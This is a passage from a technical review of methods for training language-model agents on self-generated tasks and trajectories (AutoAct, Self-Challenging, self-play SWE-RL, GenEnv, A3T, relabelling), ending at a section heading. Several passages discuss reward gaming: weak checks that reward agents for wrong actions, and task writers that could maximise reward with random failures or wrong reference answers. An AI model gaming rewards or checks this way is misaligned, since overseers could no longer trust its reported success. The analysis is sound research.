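If r = 0.58, the share of correct answers in the Self-Instruct sample, and a = 0.5, then 93% of the kept trajectories are correct when two false answers agree only 10% of the time, but only 73% are correct when they agree half the time. The filter thus depends on the model making different mistakes on its two tries. In a multiple-choice test with four options, two false answers agree a third of the time by chance, and more often if the same misconception affects both.

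Search tools reduce this risk because they bring in text that the model did not write. The search result on the moon question listed both landings with their dates, which gave the agent a chance to notice the conflict. But the tools can only improve the agent's attempt, so if the agent finds the right answer through search and the written answer is false, the filter still discards that trajectory.

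The filter can also favour easy questions, since a model is most likely to give the same answer twice when the fact is well known. Many of the invented HotpotQA questions were already easy, such as which ocean contains the deepest point on Earth, who made the first powered flight, and what Mr Darcy's estate is called in *Pride and Prejudice*. A model can answer these from memory, whereas the example about Arno Schmidt needs two linked facts.

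### Where the gains stopped

Performance on HotpotQA levelled off at about 200 training trajectories for all three sizes of Llama 2. Qiao and colleagues suspect that self-instruct draws on a limited stock of knowledge. As the model writes more questions, it has less new knowledge to use and produces more near-duplicates, which the filter for exact repeats doesn't catch. They expect more varied questions to help most.

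FireAct's gains beyond 500 trajectories partly support this explanation, since people wrote its questions. However, GPT-4 wrote its trajectories, so the comparison varies the source of both the questions and the trajectories.

In another test, AutoAct trained the smaller models on trajectories from larger ones. The 7B model did better with data from the 13B model than with its own, and better still with data from the 70B model. Scores still levelled off at a similar number of trajectories, but at a higher level when the data came from a stronger model. For this weak student, data quality mattered more than whether the data were on-policy.

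This is also distillation, although it avoids closed models. A developer who can run Llama-2-70B may be better off using it to teach the 7B model, which Llama 2's licence allows. Self-generated data make more sense for the 70B model, which had no larger model in its family to learn from.

AutoAct's independence has other limits. Its web searches require a paid key for Microsoft's Bing, so the developer depends on an outside company for some of the observations. People also had to write the examples and describe the tools. The tests covered only questions with short answers, and Qiao and colleagues had added "for QA" (question answering) to the subtitle by the time they presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in August 2024.

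### What later work changed

As next steps, Qiao and colleagues proposed repeating the cycle of generation and training, moving to more realistic tasks such as web browsing and household robotics, and adding more knowledge to the invented questions. For interactive tasks, they had begun to study agents that explore an environment at random instead of writing questions first.

Two similar systems create tasks from what happened in a real environment, so the tasks depend less on what the model can remember. In *OS-Genesis* (2024), an agent explores apps and websites freely, and a model then works backwards from its actions to tasks that they would accomplish. WebRL writes new tasks based on those the agent has failed, according to the review of the field in *WebSynthesis* (2025).

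*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) went back to a stronger teacher, concluding that using the base model as its own teacher "remains challenging" because the model does not always correct its own mistakes appropriately. This fits the weak reflection that Qiao and colleagues observed.

The most direct successor in question answering is a system from Meta and the University of Illinois. Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, trained two copies of the same Qwen2.5 model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia passage and can search for more before it writes a question, so the answer should come from a text and not from memory. The solver then makes n attempts. If k of them match the proposer's answer, the proposer receives a reward of

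(n − k)/(n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With five attempts, a question that the solver gets right once earns 1 and a question it gets right four times earns 0.25. Questions that are always or never solved earn nothing. This pushes the proposer away from the easy questions that AutoAct's filter tends to keep.

The 7B solver, trained without any human-written questions, answered 36.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly by exact match. Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions, scored 38.0%. The solver again improved little or not at all after two or three rounds of training.

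A difficult question may still not be the kind the developer wanted. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Dr. Zero with two base models and examined questions that were supposed to need several linked facts. The proposer had written more than 80% of them without searching, and most of the answers already appeared in the starting passage.

To fix this, they draw a chain of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and have the proposer turn it into a question. A frozen copy of the model then measures how likely the answer is given all the passages along the chain, and given less help, such as one passage or none. The main reward is positive only if the full chain makes the answer more likely than every one of these shortcuts does.

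Across five base models, this raised average scores on multi-step questions by 1.7 to 9.5 points over Dr. Zero. It also made training the proposer more than seven times faster, because the solver no longer has to attempt every question several times. The reference answers now come from Wikidata, so their accuracy depends on the people who maintain it rather than on the model's memory.

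## Writing new tasks and checks without a stronger model

A model that writes tasks from memory, as in AutoAct, produces repetitive tasks and some wrong answers. In an interactive environment, it also writes impossible tasks because it lacks information about what the environment contains. For example, an online shop's documentation may describe a function for returning orders without listing the orders. A model given only this documentation may write a task about returning order #W000001 when no such order exists, so every attempt will fail.

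Extra attempts at the same tasks don't make up for a shortage of tasks. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own successful attempts at calculation tasks. With 200 tasks, more attempts per task raised success on the training tasks but slightly lowered it on the test tasks. With 400 tasks, the extra attempts raised test success only marginally, and with 800 they raised it steadily. A developer without a stronger model therefore needs the student to write many different tasks, each with a reliable check.

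### Exploring first, then writing the task

In the method of Zhou and colleagues, one model plays two roles. As the challenger it writes tasks, and as the executor it attempts them. The challenger starts by using the environment's tools to look around. In tau-bench's retail environment, it receives a customer's ID, looks up that customer's account and orders, and can try out changes. It then writes a task in four parts, a format called Code-as-Task:

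- **Instruction**: a text that tells a simulated customer what to ask for.
- **Verification function**: a program that inspects the shop's database after an attempt and decides if the attempt succeeded.
- **Example solution**: code that should complete the task.
- **Failure cases**: three pieces of code that come close to completing the task but should not pass.

A script resets the database and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the example solution passes the verification function and every failure case fails it. Otherwise, the challenger receives the error message and can revise the task.

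In one task that passed, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard and have the refund sent to her PayPal account. The verification function looks up the order and checks the returned item and the refund account. The table compares this check with a weaker one that looks only for a return request, using an illustrative solution and failure cases:

| Code | Check on item and refund account | Check for any return request |
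|---|---|---|
| Solution: return the skateboard, refund to PayPal | Pass | Pass |
| Failure case 1: return a different item | Fail | Pass |
| Failure case 2: refund to a credit card | Fail | Pass |
| Failure case 3: exchange the skateboard | Fail | Fail |
| Outcome | Task kept | Task discarded |

Llama did write checks as weak as the one on the right. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the check only confirmed that someone had modified the order, so swapping the bottle for the wrong item would also have passed.

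The filter catches only the mistakes that the failure cases cover. The published check for the skateboard looks only at the first item on the return list, so an agent that returned the skateboard and a second item could pass. The filter would catch this flaw only if one of the failure cases made the same mistake.

### What the filter removes and what it misses

Most of the generated tasks have to be discarded. In the retail environment, 47.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's tasks had a verification function that ran, 9.5% also had a solution that passed it, and 5.2% met every condition. At that rate, producing 800 usable tasks takes about 15,400 attempts. Across the four environments in the experiment, the team spent 188 hours on task generation, rollouts and fine-tuning with eight A100 GPUs. Task generation took 80 of those hours.

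One of the researchers read 50 rollouts for each version of the filter to find out what each part contributes. When the challenger wrote only a verification function, many rollouts failed because the task was impossible. Requiring a working solution removed many of those tasks but led to more false passes, in which the agent earned a reward for doing the wrong thing.

For example, suppose that 10% of tasks have a check that accepts anything, while the other 90% have a sound check but a solution that works only one time in ten. The filter keeps all of the bad tasks (10% of the total) and a tenth of the sound ones (9%), so more than half of the remaining tasks have a useless check. Failure cases remove these tasks, because a check that accepts anything also accepts the failure cases. With failure cases, the researcher found no false passes in 50 rollouts, although a sample of that size can't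 rule out a rate of a few per cent.

Many surviving tasks were still impossible, because the script compares the programs only with each other and doesn't test the instruction. The challenger can write "Help me return one of my latest orders" along with a check that accepts only one particular order. The example solution names that order, so the task passes, but the executor has to guess which one. Such tasks waste rollouts, but few bad trajectories enter the training set because rejection fine-tuning drops failed attempts.

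The filter can also reduce the variety of tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the challenger, the tasks that passed the filter had solutions of more similar length than the unfiltered tasks did. With Llama-3.1-70B, the spread of solution lengths stayed about the same.

### Results with Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tau-bench's retail and airline environments and on two environments from another benchmark, M³ToolEval. One of the M³ToolEval environments involves calculations such as travel budgets, and the other involves finding facts on invented web pages. Zhou and colleagues generated 800 tasks and 12,000 rollouts, then fine-tuned the 8B model on the successful rollouts.

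They compared this with Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier self-improvement method. In PAE, the model writes tasks from the documentation or the first web page alone and judges attempts by reading them. They also tried distillation, in which Llama-3.1-70B attempted the tasks that the 8B model had written. The table gives the 8B model's success rates in per cent:

| Training data | Calculation | Web browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
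|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| PAE, own successes | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Self-Challenging, own successes | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
| Self-Challenging, 70B model's successes | 33.3 | 41.2 | 28.7 | 7.5 | 27.8 |
| Self-Challenging, all of the 70B model's attempts | 43.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 32.2 |

The average score almost doubled when the model trained on its own data, but more than 60% of the total improvement came from web browsing. The airline score rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 airline tasks attempted four times each, in which case successes would have risen from three to five out of 120 attempts.

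Training the 8B model on a stronger teacher's attempts raised its average to 32.2%, but about half of the teacher's advantage came from its failed attempts. When the 8B model trained only on the teacher's successes, it averaged 27.8%. Training on the model's own successes worked about as well for calculation and better for web browsing. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from retail, where the 8B model rarely succeeded before training.

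Task quality mattered less when the model learned from a teacher. Distillation on PAE's tasks gave an average of 30.1%, only two points lower than on Self-Challenging tasks. Distillation used every trajectory, so it didn't need a check, whereas self-training uses the check to select what the model learns from. The 70B teacher could also do something sensible with a vague request.

The rejection fine-tuning results may understate how much a model can learn from these tasks. On calculation, online reinforcement learning with the self-written tasks reached 43.2%, the same as distillation from the 70B model. But it was less stable, and without careful tuning, one algorithm's score fell to zero late in training. Reinforcement learning worked even better with 800 tasks that the model generated from hand-written examples and the researchers inspected.

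Zhou and colleagues found that training mainly taught rules specific to each environment, such as asking a customer for an email address and postcode before looking up the account. A single model trained on data from all four environments averaged 23.0%, no better than separate models.

### Does exploration itself help?

PAE lacks both exploration and verification programs, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of exploration. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. The model that writes the tasks explores the environment, chooses a task and carries it out. A script saves the final state of the environment, and a later attempt succeeds if it makes the same changes. The model therefore doesn't have to write a verification program, which could contain errors, and its own attempt shows that the final state is reachable.

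When the task writer explored the environment first instead of working from a description of it, the trained agent's success rate rose from 59.3% to 65.7% on ALFWorld, from 4.8% to 24.7% on ScienceWorld, and from 29.5% to 45.8% on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Some of these gains may come from better checks, because without exploration the system had no saved state and had to treat the most common result among the agent's attempts as correct.

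The full system also gives partial credit for reaching intermediate states. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own version of Self-Challenging, using Qwen3-4B for the first two benchmarks and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for AppWorld:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
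| Reinforcement learning on human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |

Human-made tasks still gave the best results, but AppWorld reports that data generation took five months. Training on self-written tasks and then on human-made ones raised the ScienceWorld score to 63.3%, though that model also trained for more steps than the one that used only human-made tasks.

### Matching difficulty to the agent

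A possible task can still be useless for training if it is too easy or too hard. When reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the chance that G independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With four attempts, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.1 and 8% when p is 0.02. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts to repair software bugs that a model had created for training. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in three, so 79% of the groups gave no training signal.

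Tasks that suit the agent at the start become too easy as it improves, so a fixed dataset works only for a while. Many systems also train the model that writes the tasks, rewarding it for tasks that the agent solves some of the time. Dr. Zero does this for search questions, and *Tool-R0* (2026) does it for tool use, with a task writer and a solver that start from the same model. *Tool-R0* also removes duplicate tasks and orders the rest by difficulty.

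A task's success rate is a rough guide to what an agent can learn from it. *SearchMaster* (2026) notes that the rate measures how often a search agent answers correctly, but not whether the question needs more than a shallow lookup.

### Breaking and repairing software

A model can create software tasks by breaking a working program and then learn by repairing it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Meta model to do both, with one set of parameters and a different prompt for each role.

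In the breaking role, the model receives a codebase with its dependencies installed. It works out how to run the tests, then deletes substantial pieces of code or undoes past changes so that some tests fail. It then removes or weakens tests that expose the bug. In the repairing role, the model receives the broken code and the original versions of the removed or weakened tests, and has to make those tests pass.

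If the model deletes the leap-year code from a calendar program, along with the test for 29 February, the repair task is the broken program plus the deleted test. Nobody has to describe the bug in English, and such a description would be hard to check automatically.

Before accepting a bug, a script confirms that enough tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail after the change. It also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't fix any failing test, that file was irrelevant to the bug, and the script rejects the task. To prevent cheating, the system deletes the version history, which could reveal the answer, and puts back the original test files before judging a repair.

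Failed repairs provide more tasks. The model receives the code left by an earlier attempt and tries again. These bugs include mistakes the model made while trying to write correct code, so they are more varied than deletions.

The reward for creating a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the script's checks | −1 |
| All repairs fail or all succeed | −0.8 |
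| Some repairs succeed | 1 − 1.8s |

With eight attempts, a bug that the model repairs once earns 0.775, and one that it repairs seven times earns −0.575.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written issues and tests from the same codebases. It improved even though the benchmarks describe bugs in English and the self-play tasks never did.

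The difficulty reward contributed little to this. When Wei and colleagues based the reward only on whether a bug passed the script's checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy, and that the model can't learn from a single number what made a bug hard.

The instructions for breaking code made a clearer difference. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned little from them. A mixture of deletions and reversed changes worked best. A model that created bugs throughout training also did better than one that only repaired bugs from earlier runs.

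Rewarding a task writer for difficulty could stop learning. Wei and colleagues point out that a task writer with enough freedom could make a program fail at random and set the failure rate that earns the most reward. It could also keep making one narrow skill harder, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. They recommend basing tasks on varied real code and limiting how far the task writer strays from its instructions.

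Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, observed a milder form of this drift. They let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model make any edit that broke a short program. The model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its performance on realistic bugs rose and then fell, most of all on bugs people had made. Adding 900 realistic bugs to the repair training and rewarding the model for creating similar ones raised the average repair rate by seven points over plain self-play. Wei and colleagues' system may have avoided the problem because it restricted how the model could break code.

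Other teams saw smaller gains from self-play. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reported a 4.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified over three rounds, with signs of a plateau. Liang and colleagues measured a rise from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, about the size of the variation between evaluation runs. They started from only 101 software issues and used Qwen3-Coder, which had already been trained extensively on software tasks. The original experiment used 512 GPUs and a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

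### GenEnv: a task writer that aims for 50% success

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, applied difficulty control to household tasks, tool use, factual questions and travel planning. They call their task writer an environment simulator, but it generates whole tasks and does not simulate the response to each action. The simulator and the agent both start as Qwen2.5-7B. The simulator takes one of 544 existing training tasks and writes variations, each with a reference answer or a check. If the agent solves k of n variations, its success rate is p̂ = k/n, and the simulator's reward is

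R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β controls how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from 50%.

The target of 50% comes from a simple model of learning. Suppose an attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the size of the update depends on the difference between the reward and its average, p. The average squared difference is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. This assumes that successes and failures would otherwise produce updates of similar size.

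The agent is trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The simulator is fine-tuned on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. The system leaves out any batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. With four variations per batch, only batches with exactly two successes would remain, and they would all earn the same reward, so weighting by reward would have no further effect. Larger batches could pass the filter with different success rates and so earn different rewards.

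The agent's average score across five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Its ALFWorld score rose from 14.2 to 54.5, but this test scored single steps, so the result isn't comparable with ALFWorld scores for whole games. Its TravelPlanner score rose only from 14.3 to 16.6.

On a tool-use benchmark, tasks from the trained simulator gave results 12.3% better than tasks from an untrained one, which suggests that the difficulty reward helped here. The trained simulator's tasks also slightly outperformed a fixed set written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a validation score of 0.458 against 0.438.

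Guo and colleagues say that GenEnv needed 3.3 times less synthetic data than Gemini's method, but that figure seems to exclude the tasks that the simulator kept generating. The untrained simulator wrote four variations of each task in every pass through the data. Over ten passes, a trained simulator working at the same rate would write 21,760 variations, while the largest Gemini dataset had 1,777 examples. The result is better evidence that a small model can replace Gemini as the task writer than that GenEnv needs less data.

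The 50% target can also reward the simulator for writing wrong answers. If half of the reference answers in a batch are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly scores 50%, and the simulator earns the maximum reward. The system checks that answers have the right format and that the checking code runs, but this doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. The benchmark gains suggest that many of the answers were good enough to learn from.

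### What people and outside models still supply

In all three systems, the student does the acting and writes the reasoning. They differ in who writes the tasks and judges success:

| System | Writing tasks | Judging | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging | Student | Programs that the student wrote | Tools, databases, web pages and example tasks |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Student | Existing tests that the student selected | Codebases with tests, and machines set up to run them |
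| GenEnv | Second copy of the student's starting model | Answers and checks, many of them from the simulator | 544 starting tasks and the tool descriptions |

None of these systems needs a stronger model to write tasks, act or judge during training. In the Self-Challenging experiments, Llama-3.1-8B also played the customer, and GPT-4o took that role only in the final tau-bench tests. Self-play SWE-RL uses no written issues, but it still depends on earlier human work because the tests used to check each repair must already exist in the codebase.

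Additions to these methods can still bring in outside models. Some of the realistic bugs that Choi and colleagues used came from failed programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b, and they used a separate embedding model, voyage-code-3, to measure how closely new bugs resembled the realistic ones. Liang and colleagues describe the first round in their experiments as distillation from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so even their student-only self-play may have started with a stronger model's help.

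## Finding successes on tasks the model usually fails

A developer who needs an agent for particular tasks can't always swap the hard ones for easier ones. Rejection fine-tuning learns only from successes, so the developer has to find some first. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
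|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Plain sampling collects successes mostly from easy tasks. If 100 tasks have a success rate of 80% and another 100 have a rate of 5%, eight attempts at each task would yield about 640 successes from the first group and 40 from the second. Success rates are often low on long tasks. *E3-TIR* (2026) gives the example of a task that needs ten correct tool calls in a row. An agent that gets each call right half the time completes it about once in a thousand attempts.

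Real task sets can be even more lopsided. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) sorted 3,200 coding tasks by how often a Qwen3-8B agent solved them. The agent succeeded in 99.4% of attempts at the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% at the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% at the 1,771 hard ones. One attempt at each task would give about 349 successes, 340 of them from the easy group.

### When more attempts are enough

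The simplest approach is to try the failed tasks more times. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each maths problem two attempts, then ten more if it is still unsolved, then another 100. In *DART-Math* (2024), maths models given enough attempts reached a correct final answer on more than 99% of the problems in a 500-problem test. Repeated attempts take more computation on agent tasks. One of Hou and colleagues' models averaged 84 turns per coding attempt, so 100 attempts at a single task would take more than 8,000 turns.

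A task can look impossible because the limit on answer length is too low or because the model gets too few attempts. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for each answer from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6% for the same model. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard after 64 failures in a row, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%.

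If the rate is zero, more attempts are wasted. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps because the model never solved the task. A model may still improve on such tasks by training on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all 3,200 of Hou and colleagues' tasks raised success on the hard group from 0.2% to 6.4%. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrote hard problems in easier formats, and a model fine-tuned on its own successes then did better on the original versions too.

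### Trying another action and explaining it afterwards

Repeating an attempt helps little when the agent makes the same mistake every time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, made the agent try something else. Their system, A3T, trains Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. For each training task that the model failed, it composes new attempts as follows:

1. At about half the steps, a script replaces the agent's choice with an action picked at random.
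2. The script shows the record so far and the random action to ActRe, which is GPT-3.5 with a prompt that asks it to explain actions. ActRe writes a reason for the action.
3. The script puts the reason before the action, which gives the record the usual ReAct order, and runs the action.
4. At the end of the attempt, the environment scores it, and the script keeps the trajectory only if it succeeded.

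Acting on its own in one WebShop task, the agent bought the first product on the first page and earned two-thirds of the maximum reward. In a composed attempt, it opened that product, then the ninth, then the first again. It then moved to the second page and bought the fourth product there, which matched the request exactly.

Random actions can help an agent get past a step it usually fails. Suppose a task has one critical step with 20 possible actions, and the agent picks the right one 1% of the time. Choosing at random half the time raises this to 3%, and the chance of getting past the step at least once in 40 attempts from 33% to 70%. But random actions also disrupt steps the agent would have got right. This does little harm in ALFWorld, where the agent can usually walk back, but it could ruin most attempts in an environment with irreversible actions.

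Yang and colleagues composed 40 attempts for each ALFWorld task that the agent failed. On WebShop, to save money, they made at least three attempts per task, then stopped once one had succeeded or they had made 20. GPT-3.5 initially solved 82% of the 600 ALFWorld training tasks, and after one round of composed attempts the collection contained a success for 99%. On WebShop, the share of the 2,300 training tasks with a success rose from 40.0% to 61.1% after one round and 73.9% after three.

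The random actions may not fully explain the new successes. The agent that made the new attempts had already learned from GPT-3.5's successes, and the experiment did not compare these attempts with the same number made without random actions.

### Training against the failure

A3T also trains on the agent's failures. Each trajectory τ gets a score R(τ), which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure that the agent produced on its own. Failed composed attempts are left out. Training then increases

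J = (1/M) Σ R(τ) log p(τ)

where M is the number of trajectories and p(τ) is the probability that the model gives to the text of the trajectory, including the observations. Successes become more likely and failures less likely. If failures scored 0 instead, this would be ordinary rejection fine-tuning.

For a task with one failure f and K successes s₁ to s_K, the sum contains

Σ log p(sₖ) − log p(f) = (1 − 1/K) Σ log p(sₖ) + (1/K) Σ [log p(sₖ) − log p(f)]

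The first term on the right rewards imitating the successes, while the second rewards only a wider gap in likelihood between success and failure. With a single success, the first term disappears, and the model can improve its objective by making both trajectories less likely, as long as the failure's likelihood falls faster.

For example, suppose an update lowers log p from −50 to −60 for each success and from −50 to −80 for the failure. With one success, the objective rises from 0 to 20, even though the model is now less likely to repeat the success. With four successes, the objective falls from −150 to −160, so training doesn't favor the update. Extra successes reduce the problem but don't remove it, because making the failure even less likely can always raise the objective.

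Yang and colleagues therefore wanted several successes for each failure. Failures made up about 4% of the training texts for ALFWorld and 10 to 13% for WebShop, so successes far outnumbered them on average. But the WebShop stopping rule can prevent this on the hardest tasks. If the first success comes on the tenth attempt, the search ends there, with only one success (K = 1).

The evidence that the −1 score helps is modest. After one round on WebShop, the agent trained with the contrastive objective succeeded on 49.0% of the 500 test tasks, compared with 45.6% for the agent trained on successes alone, a difference of 17 tasks. On the validation tasks the two were almost equal, at 43.0% and 42.5%.

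### A3T's results and GPT-3.5's share of the work

The table gives success rates on test tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Round | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0: trained on GPT-3.5's successes | 86% | 45.4% |
| 1 | 94% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 96% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 95% | 49.0% |

The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, and the results of the later rounds differ by only two or three of them. The first round of composed attempts added 11 successes. Much of the gain came from tasks that require finding and placing two objects, which the agent had often failed. It solved eight of these 17 tasks before the round and 16 after it. On WebShop, the agent came close to the 50.0% success rate of average human shoppers, while experts reached 59.6%.

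A3T is only partly independent of closed models. GPT-3.5 produced all the trajectories for round 0, and training on them took the student to 86% on ALFWorld before it had contributed any of its own. GPT-3.5 also wrote every inserted reason in the later rounds. Yang and colleagues did not test whether Mistral-7B could write these reasons itself.

### Borrowing a few steps from a larger model

A stronger model can suggest better alternatives than random choice. When the student fails every attempt at a task, Hou and colleagues' method, SPLICE, gives one failed attempt and the test results to a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. The Qwen model picks a point where the attempt could have gone differently and writes three short continuations from there. The student then finishes the task three times from the end of each continuation.

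In one coding task, the student made three attempts after each of three continuations. It never succeeded after the first, succeeded once after the second and succeeded all three times after the third. SPLICE discarded the first continuation because the student couldn't make use of it, and trained the student on the other two, with weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

| Training of the Qwen3-8B agent | Initially failed tasks solved after training | SWE-bench Verified |
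|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 8.1% | 15.9% |
| With complete solutions from the larger model | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| With short continuations (SPLICE) | 18.9% | 25.7% |

The larger model found a successful trajectory in 55.1% of attempts when it wrote complete solutions and 30.7% when it wrote short continuations, yet the student learned more from the continuations. This fits the argument for on-policy data, since most of each of those trajectories stays close to what the student would do. But SPLICE needs a much larger model throughout training, so it is less independent than A3T.

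### Changing the goal instead of the actions

Relabelling keeps the failed trajectory and changes the task. If an agent was asked to buy a red mug and bought a blue one, the trajectory is a correct example of buying a blue mug. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that replaces the intended goal with the one the agent reached. With language agents, a model also has to work out what the agent achieved and describe it as a request.

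*Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this to websites, desktop software and code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads documentation, writes three tasks for each document and attempts them. It then writes new instructions that match what it did. One task was to load a file from Google Drive into BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, but the model chose Google Cloud Storage as the source. The new instruction was to link a file in Google Cloud Storage to BigQuery.

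Claude also labels fragments of each trajectory. For example, from the step that opened a dataset named "demo", it wrote a question about when that dataset was created. A trajectory with n actions has n(n + 1)/2 unbroken fragments, so 13 actions give 91 possible examples. For WebArena, 10,734 trajectories became 185,635 examples. Claude and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then checked each example, and 109,276 remained after filtering.

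| Student and benchmark | Before training | Original instructions | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B, WebArena | 4.7% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Codestral-22B, OSWorld | 2.2% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| CodeGemma-7B, WebArena | 3.3% | 6.2% | 17.9% |
| CodeGemma-7B, OSWorld | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |

Relabelling made a large difference, but it both corrected the instructions and multiplied the number of examples. Su and colleagues also trained Codestral on equal-sized samples of relabelled data. On WebArena, fragments of fewer than five steps gave 13.5%, trajectories of ten or more steps gave 10.6%, and a mixture of lengths gave 15.4%. Much of the rise to 27.8% therefore seems to depend on the amount of data. Claude also helped grade the WebArena test answers, which could favour student models that had learned to write like Claude.

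### AgentHER: relabelling only the failures

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, worked with failures that ordinary pipelines discard. GPT-3.5 attempted 612 WebArena tasks repeatedly, which gave 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories for training. A further 200 tasks served as the test. The failures pass through four stages:

1. A detector classifies each failure and drops trajectories with nothing useful in them or with serious errors, such as invented observations.
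2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved, using only facts in the observations.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a new goal, in up to three tries, and Qwen2.5-72B checks it against the trajectory. In the normal case, both must report a confidence of at least 0.5.
4. A script turns the result into training examples. Some are pairs that teach the student to prefer the trajectory under its new goal to the same trajectory under the old one.

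Relabelling the failures with new goals recovered 2,144 of the 3,000 for $2.98 in model costs, or about 0.14 cents each. Qwen2.5-7B solved 8.2% of the test tasks before training, 17.8% after training on the successes alone, and 26.5% after training on the successes and the relabelled failures. Training on the same failures with their original goals gave only 13.9%.

Some of the improvement may come from seeing more pages and valid actions, whatever the stated goal. When Ding assigned new goals at random, the student still scored 20.4%, higher than when it trained on the successes alone.

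Relabelling also helps little when the agent achieves nothing. In 12% of the WebArena failures, the agent repeated the same action three or more times, and AgentHER could use only about a fifth of those trajectories, compared with 78% of the others. Even a good new label doesn't provide a successful trajectory for the original task. In one example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and opened late on Sundays. The new goal asked only for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, so an agent trained on the trajectory doesn't learn from it how to meet the harder conditions.

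### Relabelling without an outside model

Learn-by-interact and the first round of AgentHER are forms of distillation, because another model does the acting. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which Llama-3.1-8B did everything. The model explored websites without a set task, and every four steps it tried to describe what it had done so far as a user's request. If it judged that the description didn't fit, the attempt ended.

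| System | Acting | Writing reasons or new goals | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3T | GPT-3.5 in round 0, then the student with random actions | GPT-3.5 for the inserted reasons | Environment |
| Learn-by-interact | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| AgentHER, first round | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B |
| NNetNav, self-training | Student | Student | Student |

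From 200 attempts on each of WebArena's five websites, Llama produced 302 usable examples. Training on them raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%, with all the improvement on the shopping and maps sites. An increase from one success to five on a test of about 95 tasks would give these percentages, so chance could account for part of the gain. The same model reached 16.3% on the full benchmark after training on 4,695 examples from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Those examples were probably better, but there were also 15 times as many.

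### Plausible labels and invented reasons

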